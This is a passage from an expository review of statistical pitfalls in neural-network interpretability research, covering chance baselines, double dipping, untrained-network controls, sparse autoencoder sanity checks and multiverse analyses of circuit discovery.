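- the overlap between two separate samples of prompts from the same task, with as many prompts in each sample as in the comparison between tasks;
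- the chance overlap p/(2 − p), or its equivalent for sets of unequal size or mixed types of component.

The curve for two samples of the same task shows how much overlap is achievable given the noise in the rankings. An overlap of 0.12 between addition and logic is a sign of specialisation if two samples of addition prompts overlap by 0.80, but not if they overlap by only 0.15. The distance between the curves also shows where in the rankings any specialisation lies. In the results of Han and colleagues, the overlap within domains stays between 9.8% and 14.1% at all four cut-offs, while the overlap between domains rises from 2.4% to 10.2%, so the specialised neurons are concentrated at the top of the rankings.

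The same approach works for the activation threshold in LAPE. A researcher can vary it around zero and plot how many neurons remain language-specific, then repeat this with one language left out at a time.

For SAE features, it is useful to plot the fraction of matched pairs with a similarity above c, for every c from 0 to 1. The "30% shared" figure is the height of this curve at c = 0.7. If no similarity is negative, the area under the curve is the mean similarity. In the example with two groups of features, the curve is at 100% until c = 0.69 and at 30% from there to 1, so the area is 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.78. Publishing the whole curve would let readers recover both the shared percentage and the mean, and see whether the features below the threshold narrowly miss it or have no counterpart at all.

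## Would chance selection or an untrained network give the same finding?

When a researcher ranks neurons by score, one will come first even if none of them is related to the task. The top score depends on how many neurons the researcher searched and how many examples the benchmark has. The best neuron can therefore score higher on one benchmark than on another even if no neuron is related to either task.

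### The best of 100,000 useless neurons

Suppose a model has 100,000 independent neurons, and none of them carries any information about whether a statement is false. On a benchmark with n₁ false and n₀ true statements, the AUC of one such neuron averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

σ = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12 n₁n₀)).

If a neuron's activations are unrelated to the label, its AUC has a standard deviation σ of 0.041 with 100 statements per class and 0.013 with 1,000. The best of N such neurons has an AUC of about 0.5 + z × σ, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.56/N.

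| Neurons searched | z | Best AUC, 100 per class | Best AUC, 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

A researcher who searches all 100,000 neurons will find, by chance alone, one with an AUC of 0.68 on the benchmark with 100 statements per class and one with an AUC of 0.56 on the benchmark with 1,000. The smaller benchmark appears to have the stronger neuron, but the whole difference comes from its size. A real but weak neuron is also harder to identify on the smaller benchmark. If its true AUC is 0.60, about 730 useless neurons will score above 0.60 on the smaller benchmark, and none will on the larger one.

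Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the best score. If the 100,000 neurons came in groups of 100 near-duplicates, they would give only 1,000 separate chances to score well, and the best AUC would be about 0.63 on the smaller benchmark. If every pair of neurons had scores with the same correlation r instead, the best AUC would average 0.5 + z√(1 − r) × σ, which is also 0.63 for r = 0.5. In this second case, the scores would also shift together between samples of statements, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the best score on a single benchmark could be well above or below the average.

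Nobody knows the full pattern of correlations in a real model, but a researcher doesn't need it. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search many times gives the distribution of the best score under chance, with the correlations between neurons intact. (Gröger and colleagues used the same idea to calibrate similarity scores.)

A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100,000 neurons and a level of 5%, a neuron needs an AUC above 0.70 on the smaller benchmark or 0.563 on the larger one. This is stricter than necessary when neurons are correlated. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected neurons. It selects the k neurons with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/N, q is the tolerated share,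 and N is the number of neurons tested. With q = 10%, a researcher can select 500 of 100,000 neurons if the 500th smallest p-value is 0.0005 or lower, and should expect up to 50 of them to be false discoveries.

These corrections show which neurons are probably related to the label. They don't make a selected neuron's AUC accurate, because a neuron is more likely to pass if chance raised its AUC in that sample.

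### Selecting and testing on the same data

An unbiased score requires new data. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), a paper about brain scans, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called using the same data for selection and testing "double dipping". They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42%) contained such an analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

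Kriegeskorte and colleagues' first demonstration shows that splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't help if the split comes after voxel selection. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures from several categories and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain volume) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It identified both the picture category and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they repeated the selection without the test runs, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy for the picture category fell to about 75% but remained significantly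 above chance.

The same order of steps matters in a language model. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, so a linear classifier without a penalty can perfectly separate almost any 2,000 training answers, even with shuffled labels. In cross-validation, each part of the data serves once as the test set, and the researcher has to repeat the selection each time.

The second demonstration applies to claims that a neuron matters more for one task than for another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, correcting properly for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, four times as often as it should have been, because the selection had favoured voxels whose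 noise happened to be high in A.

Researchers make the same mistake when they select a neuron on benchmark A and then compare its scores on A and B. The best of the 100,000 useless neurons would have an AUC of 0.68 on the statements used to select it and about 0.50 on any other benchmark, so it would look specific to A. A fair comparison tests the neuron on new statements from A as well as statements from B.

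### Random units as a baseline

Testing a finding on new data rules out luck in the original sample, but not accidental relations that hold in every sample. For example, if false answers tend to be longer than true ones, any neuron that responds to length will predict falsehood on new data too. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on randomly chosen units.

Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with randomly chosen neurons in the original H-neuron study and found that random neurons often carry a good deal of signal. One of their test sets asks about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, so any confident answer is a hallucination. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using H-neurons classified 91.1% of cases correctly, and one using random neurons classified 80.9% correctly. The H-neurons therefore beat random neurons by only 10 points, though they beat guessing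 by 41. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons did worse than random ones on the same questions (43.1% against 50.6%). This is the one exception, among 24 comparisons, to the paper's statement that H-neurons outperform random neurons across all models and settings.

Gao and colleagues matched only the number of neurons. For a closer match, the random neurons should also come from the same layers, because some layers contain more information about the answer than others. They should be active about as often, because a neuron that is almost always inactive can neither predict nor influence much, and have activations of similar size, because zeroing a large activation disturbs the model more than zeroing a small one.

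Cavus and colleagues matched the layers when they tested whether H-neurons affect a model's answers. They multiplied the neurons' activations by 0 or by 2 and measured the share of correct answers.

| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-neurons × 0 | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-neurons × 2 | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

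They report that suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy significantly (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) and that suppressing random neurons did not reproduce the effect. But both p-values are for comparisons between suppressing the H-neurons and leaving the model unchanged, not between H-neurons and random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-neurons. On BioASQ, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from suppressing the H-neurons, so arbitrary neurons can evidently cause changes of this size. Oddly, accuracy also fell in both models whether the H-neurons were suppressed or amplified, which suggests that changing these neurons disrupts the models generally.

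One random set gives only one number for comparison. With 99 matched random sets, a researcher could see how often random neurons have as large an effect as the selected ones, and could obtain a p-value as low as 0.01.

### Neuron 4288

*Neuron 4288*, a small audit from a course project, shows how selection can make one neuron look important. The project repeated the H-neuron procedure and obtained a classifier with 38 positively weighted neurons and an accuracy of 76.5%. Neuron 4288 in layer 20 stood out by far the most, with a weight of 12.17, and seemed to be a possible hub for hallucination.

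The ranking depended on the strength of the L1 penalty, which is the inverse of the setting C.

| C | Rank of neuron 4288 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or lower | not selected |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 |

On its own, the neuron had an AUC of 0.590, while the best single neuron had 0.703. It made the largest contribution to the classifier's prediction on only 7.4% of the answers, and removing it lowered accuracy by about one point. At C = 3, the classifier spread its weight over 219 neurons. The project dropped the idea of a hub and kept the claim that the neurons jointly detect hallucinations.

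Even the AUC of 0.590 needs a baseline. The confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy, 73.6–79.5%, implies about 800 test answers. With 400 answers per class, the best of 100,000 uninformative neurons would also have an AUC of 0.59. The reported AUC is therefore no evidence of a signal if it comes from the answers used for selection, but it is good evidence of a weak signal if it comes from separate answers.

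*Neuron 4288* describes its six tests as independent and counts all six as evidence against the hub, but several measure nearly the same thing and one is weak. The weak test found that the neuron's highest correlation with any other was 0.49. *Neuron 4288* takes this as a sign that the penalty had picked one neuron to represent a correlated group, but Cavus and colleagues set their threshold for such groups at 0.7. The dependence on C is more convincing, and it agrees with another result from Cavus and colleagues, who refitted their Gemma classifiers with an L2 penalty, which shares weight among correlated neurons instead of picking one. When the neurons selected under L1 were compared with the same number of top neurons under L2, the two sets shared only 10% of their neurons on TriviaQA, 25% on BioASQ and none on NQ-Open.

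### The dead salmon

Findings can be compared against random neurons in a trained model or against the same analysis run on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of tests. A typical human brain scan has about 100,000 voxels, so about 100 would pass by chance at an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001, which many studies used at the time.

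*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from untrained or randomised networks:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, can still look plausible after someone has randomised the model's weights (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018).
- Probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, recover linguistic information from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy.
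- Searches for circuits in toy models find many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks.
- Causal abstraction, which looks for parts of a network that behave like the steps of a proposed algorithm, can in general find such parts in random networks too, as Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025.

In the paper's own minimal example, the researchers ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each text. Many directions in these activations correlated with the review's sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the individual correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, but it would not explain the probe's success, which is real and holds on new reviews.

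They therefore propose a test against random networks. It applies the same method to the trained network and to networks with random weights, and uses the same formula for the p-value as for shuffled data. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

With 100 random networks, they tried this on three probing tasks.

| Task | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
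| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | every layer is better | no layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | every layer is better | only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Location of places (Pythia-160M) | every layer is better | the last layers are clearly better |

The sentiment result shows that an accuracy above 50% is poor evidence of learning. It doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The accuracies come from 1,000 reviews, so each has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and BERT's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers.

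An untrained network's score also varies between tasks, so comparing only trained networks' scores across benchmarks can mislead. In an invented example, probes on a trained network get 90% on parts of speech and 80% on sentiment, while probes on random networks get 85% and 60%. Training added 5 points on parts of speech and 20 on sentiment, even though the trained network's score is higher on parts of speech.

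### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the trained model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
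- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored by fuzzing, which tests whether a description identifies the tokens that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and all three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near the chance level of 0.5. The trained and random versions also had reconstruction scores much closer to each other than to the control's.

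The features themselves differed between the trained and untrained models. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. It responded to the token regardless of its meaning, which makes it easy to describe and gives it a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over tokens using its entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's share of the total activation. Entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on one token and 2.08 for one spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some high-entropy features also had high scores. In the untrained models, entropy stayed low, and features spread over many tokens had poor descriptions.

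Earlier studies reached different conclusions. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that autointerpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, so the two results may differ because of model size. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that board games are unlike language, where many concepts correspond to rare words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not have to be rare or tied to one symbol in the input.

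These replies narrow the result but don't refute it. At least in larger language models, a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that SAEs do find something more in trained models than in untrained ones, and they don't claim otherwise. Samples of only 100 features also can't rule out a small difference in the average scores.

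### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE instead. One baseline froze the decoder, which holds the feature directions, at its random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. Another froze the encoder, which determines what activates each feature, and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

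They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for autointerpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL, the benchmark that edits single facts. But the close match on RAVEL holds only for the soft-frozen version, which can learn a great deal and is far from random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, the best of 73,728 random directions would reach a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given direction.

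Results for the strictly frozen versions are more mixed. The explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces) is for a JumpReLU SAE, and the other scores are for BatchTopK SAEs.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

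Reconstruction and RAVEL distinguish the trained SAEs from both baselines, the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder. Sparse probing doesn't distinguish them from the frozen decoder, as expected, because probing uses only the activations, and that baseline's encoder was trained. The frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for probing, and it reaches three-quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing (0.15 of 0.20).

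Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. This is like picking the best of 100,000 neurons, except that the probing score comes from new texts, so luck in the sample can't explain it. A random direction that happens to lie near the one for French text distinguishes French from English on every sample. A larger SAE has more such directions, so a comparison between SAEs of different sizes needs a random baseline of each size.

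### What a random network still contains

A random network that receives real text still contains something to find, so Heap and colleagues' result is not a clear case of false discovery. Each occurrence of "trainers" enters as the same vector, and the fixed random weights transform it the same way every time, apart from the influence of the surrounding words.

Suppose the input to a single layer without non-linearities is a sum of a few concepts, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions and most entries of z are zero. If the layer has random weights W, its output is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are present in the same amounts, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with non-linearities preserve this structure and may even make it sparser. They leave open which effect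 explains the results for full-sized models.

An SAE on a random network therefore arguably describes something that is really there, the words in the input. Unlike the dead salmon, which had no reaction to the photographs, a random network does react to its input. If a trained model scores no better than a random one, the score doesn't depend on training, but the features may still be real.

Even the trained embeddings alone make a large difference to a baseline. In the experiment on places, the Pythia embeddings predicted latitude and longitude with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and adding random layers on top reduced this to about 0.38. A baseline that keeps the embeddings already contains geographical knowledge from training, so beating it shows only that the later layers added to that knowledge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends choosing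 the baseline to fit the question.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the activations | the activations are related to the label |
| Random rotation of the activations | all the information in a layer | individual neurons matter, not just the layer as a whole |
| All weights random | the words and the architecture | training contributed |
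| Random layers, trained embeddings | also what the embeddings learned | the layers contributed |
| Partly trained model | also what the model learned early | later training contributed |

The result also depends on how the weights are randomised. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random weights matched in size to the trained model's resembled the trained model more than the model at initialisation did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who used only the model at initialisation for comparison would find a larger difference and might attribute it to learned concepts.

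### Several explanations that fit equally well

A finding can pass all these tests and still be one of several that fit the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than false positives and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly when B is set to 0. A circuit with only B does the same when A is set to 0, and so does a circuit with both. Two researchers could therefore report circuits that share no components, each with a faithfulness of 1. More data or a random baseline wouldn't settle which is right, and neither would preferring the smallest circuit, since A and B are interchangeable. Another intervention would help. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only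 B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention.

The paper proposes to treat any explanation as a statistical estimate, defined by three choices: the questions μ that it should answer about the network, the set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error in each answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its expected error,

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer, e's answer)],

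averaged over questions drawn from μ. For a circuit, the usual question is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For a probe, it is what label goes with an activation. Researchers should report the error that remains, its uncertainty, and every explanation that does about equally well, and should test the result against explicit alternatives such as those in the table.

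The proposal helps with comparisons between benchmarks because μ includes the inputs. If a circuit from one benchmark contains only A and a circuit from another contains only B, the model may still work the same way on both, and the search may have stopped at a different sufficient part each time. Testing each circuit on the other benchmark, while intervening on the components it leaves out, can reveal this. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. The proposal also requires researchers to state which questions they chose, but it doesn't stop them from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation.

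## Does a finding survive when all the analytic choices vary together?

Most of the checks described so far change only one part of a specification, such as the corpus, the cut-off or the baseline. A finding can pass every such check and still fail when two parts change together. Suppose a researcher finds that ablating some neurons does more damage on benchmark A than on benchmark B. The table gives invented numbers for the extra damage on A, in standard errors, for two metrics and two kinds of ablation.

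| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy | 2.5 | −2.2 |

The researcher starts with log-probability and zero ablation. Changing only the metric gives 2.5 and changing only the ablation gives 2.6, so both checks seem to confirm the finding. Changing both reverses the finding, but a researcher who changes one setting at a time never tries that combination. The number of untried combinations grows quickly as choices are added, and with five choices and three options for each, one-at-a-time checks cover 11 of 243 specifications.

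### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analytic choices. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed the method and tried it on a psychology study by Durante and colleagues, which reported that fertility has opposite effects on religiosity in single women and women in relationships. Preparing the data required five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from the original researchers' other papers. These alternatives gave 120 valid combinations for the first sample of 275 women and 210 for the second sample of 502.

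In the first sample, the published p-value was 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 combinations were significant at the 5% level. In the second, the published value was 0.004, and 88 of the 210 combinations (42%) were significant.

The second sample also shows that checking one choice at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. There are ten ways to change a single choice in the original specification, and the result stays significant in nine of them, but most of the 210 combinations don't support it. For example, counting women who are dating as being in a relationship gives p = 0.02, and excluding women who were unsure of their dates gives p = 0.01, but doing both gives p = 0.07.

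A multiverse analysis doesn't determine which combination is right. Steegen et al. recommend using it to find the choices that matter, and then using better measurement or theory to remove those choices. In this study, a clearer question about relationships would have reduced the 210 combinations to 70.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) added a standard graph and a significance test. The graph's upper panel shows the estimates in ascending order, and the lower panel marks the choices behind each one. In one example, the paper identified 1,728 reasonable specifications for testing the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 specifications gave statistically significant support.

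The 1,728 results all come from the same storms, so they aren't independent evidence. To test them jointly, Simonsohn and colleagues rerun every specification many times with the names shuffled among the hurricanes, which gives a null baseline for the whole curve. If the full set of specifications is too large to run, they suggest using a random sample of a few thousand.

The method's results depend on which specifications are included. Simonsohn and colleagues require each one to fit the theory under test, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. Ten near-copies of a favourable specification would raise the share of favourable results without adding evidence. In a comparison of two benchmarks, each specification should apply the same choices to both and produce one estimate of the difference between them.

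### Ablation choices and resampled prompts

Researchers who measure a circuit's faithfulness face many analytic choices. They can replace activations outside the circuit with zeros, with their means over a set of prompts, or with their values on a corrupted prompt. They can do this to whole components or single connections, at every token or only at some.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices of this kind and found that seven earlier studies each combined them differently. They rescored the published IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small. The original study had mean-ablated whole components at specific tokens and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating single connections instead raised the median score well above 100%. Ablating activations at every token lowered the score, and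 some combinations of choices put it below 0%.

The type of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so swapping activations between the prompts changes nothing, and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the circuit does need the connection under that method. Three search methods based on corrupted prompts had seemed to fail on this model because the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. All three performed perfectly when the researchers compared them with the reference circuit for corrupted prompts.

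The choice of prompts also adds variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A connection's importance on a single prompt is how much the output changes when researchers replace the connection's activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt. A circuit search averages this importance over many prompts and keeps the connections with high averages. In GPT-2 Small, the exact importance of a connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

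Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap samples (prompts chosen at random, with replacement, from the original dataset) and repeated the search on each, for three models and three tasks. The circuits had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The lower overlap is surprising because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset. The experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets. The paraphrasing experiment also left out one of the three tasks, so the averages don't cover the same cases.

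Changing the method had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on a task of choosing a later year, using an instruction-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters. Overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.09. The circuits had only 10 to 33 connections. On IOI they had 3 to 12 and disagreed with the full model on 69–82% of prompts, so the IOI comparison is between circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

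### A grid of 15,840 specifications

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven analytic choices together for IOI in GPT-2 Small, taking every option from a published implementation. Mahale's motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is useful evidence of this only if two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions.

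| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective of the search | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the five ablations that use one |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

This gives 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 remained. The median overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits was 4%.

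A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a provider might file. The claim names the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit's size as sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate F is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims. If N specifications produce each claim c a total of n_c times, then

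F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

F was 73.2%, and its maximum with nine possible claims is about 89%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the second, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if a large majority of specifications support it, and considers minimum shares of 80%, 90% and 95%, all far above 41.1%.

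Mahale then asked how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one of the choices.

| Choice fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Mahale concludes that no single standard would solve the problem, but the table fixes only one choice at a time, so it can miss interactions too. In a separate analysis, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, and ablation alone for 4.4%. Mahale doesn't report a separate share for the corrupted prompt, so the 78.8% may include the prompt's own effect. Either way, fixing both choices would make the circuits much more similar in size, and might reduce the flip rate far more than fixing either one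 alone.

### How pooling different sizes reverses a result

The model has 32,491 connections, and the circuits contain between 10 and 10,000 of them. A third of the circuits have 10 connections, and more than a quarter have 10,000. This spread in size distorts every figure that pools the circuits.

Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. Across all pairs, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate (0.73 vs. 0.68), so they looked less stable than random ones, but across pairs of equal size they had a lower one (0.27 vs. 0.42).

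For example, suppose half the circuits are small and half are large, and the only possible claims are "early" and "late". If a group contains many circuits and a share p of them lead to the claim "early", the flip rate is 2p(1 − p).

| | "Early" among small circuits | "Early" among large circuits | Flip rate within each size | Pooled flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 10% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
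| Random | 70% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The discovered circuits agree better at both sizes. But the claims they support depend on size, so a small circuit and a large one support different claims 82% of the time. These mixed pairs make up half of all pairs.

In Mahale's data, 79% of pairs are mixed. The published rates imply that they disagree 85% of the time for discovered circuits and 74% for random ones. Disagreement is less common for random circuits because those with 1,000 or more connections include every component of the model, so they all lead to the same claim.

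The fixed-size comparison is also an average over very different cases, as some of the sizes show.

| Connections | Circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The discovered circuits are more stable than random ones up to 200 connections and less stable from 500 to 2,000. At 5,000 and 10,000, every circuit leads to the same claim. Leaving out those two sizes raises the fixed-size flip rates to 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.70 for random ones. The figure of 0.27 therefore understates how often claims differ at the other sizes.

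Differences in circuit size also explain most of why the median overlap is as low as 4%. A circuit with 10 connections can have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000. If every circuit in the study contained all the smaller ones, the median overlap would still be only 5%. The better evidence that the circuits really differ is that 21% of pairs have the same size, but only 1% of all pairs overlap by more than 80%.

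Mahale also points out that the two most common claims, that the circuit is in the early layers and that it is in the late layers, contradict each other. The published counts imply that all the circuits with 10,000 connections fall under "early layers, distributed". A 10-connection circuit in the late layers could be part of one of these larger circuits, so the descriptions can conflict even when the circuits are compatible.

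### Which specifications count

The threshold excluded 52% of specifications overall. It excluded only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does, but 78% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. For the other two metrics, it excluded 63% and 68%. Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%.

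Of the pairs that share a metric, 77% share comprehensiveness, so the main result on standardisation, a flip rate of 59.4%, mostly describes that metric. If everyone used logit difference instead, the rate could be much higher or lower.

It is also doubtful that all the specifications belong in one multiverse. Each option from a published implementation is defensible for some purpose, but the purposes may differ. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation for finding the one that determines which name. Two analysts who use different ablations may therefore get different circuits because they asked different questions. The same is true of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Mahale's result still matters for regulation, since a provider could use any of these methods, but it overstates the disagreement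 between analysts asking the same question.

The flip rate depends on how Mahale's program writes the claims. Other ways of dividing circuits into size classes gave rates between 70% and 77%. Claims that named only the layers gave 57%, and a simpler claim with two possible values, meant for people affected by a decision, gave 40%. Naming only the layers and comparing only circuits of equal size gave 27%. All of these rates exceed the 20% limit Mahale set in advance, but they vary too much for any one of them to serve as the error rate of circuit discovery.

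The study is a single-author preprint that tests one small model from 2019 on one task. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. Given the earlier results on ablation and resampling, the finding that disagreement remains after fixing any one choice is plausible, but how much would remain in other models is unknown.

### Many circuits or many mechanisms?

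Two circuits can differ and still describe the same mechanism, as in the earlier example of a network with two interchangeable components. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this problem, non-identifiability, from instability due to limited data. More prompts can reduce the instability but not the non-identifiability.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits do different things. They used a copying task in which a model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control that mixed the bands. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. They ran the search three times per condition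 on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

Mean overlap across models ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 for circuits from the same band and from 0.37 to 0.76 for circuits from different bands. The gap was only 0.013 to 0.032 but was statistically reliable in every model. A researcher who ran only this comparison might report that the models use special circuits for rare words.

Makou and colleagues then added the connections that the search had found in only one band to the core that all five conditions shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own band, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations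 between bands also supported a common mechanism. Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization" and suggest that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits each time.

Their tests can detect real specialisation when it is large enough. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Their tests found differences in both structure and function in those six models. The tests could still miss small effects, or specialisation in individual features or token positions.

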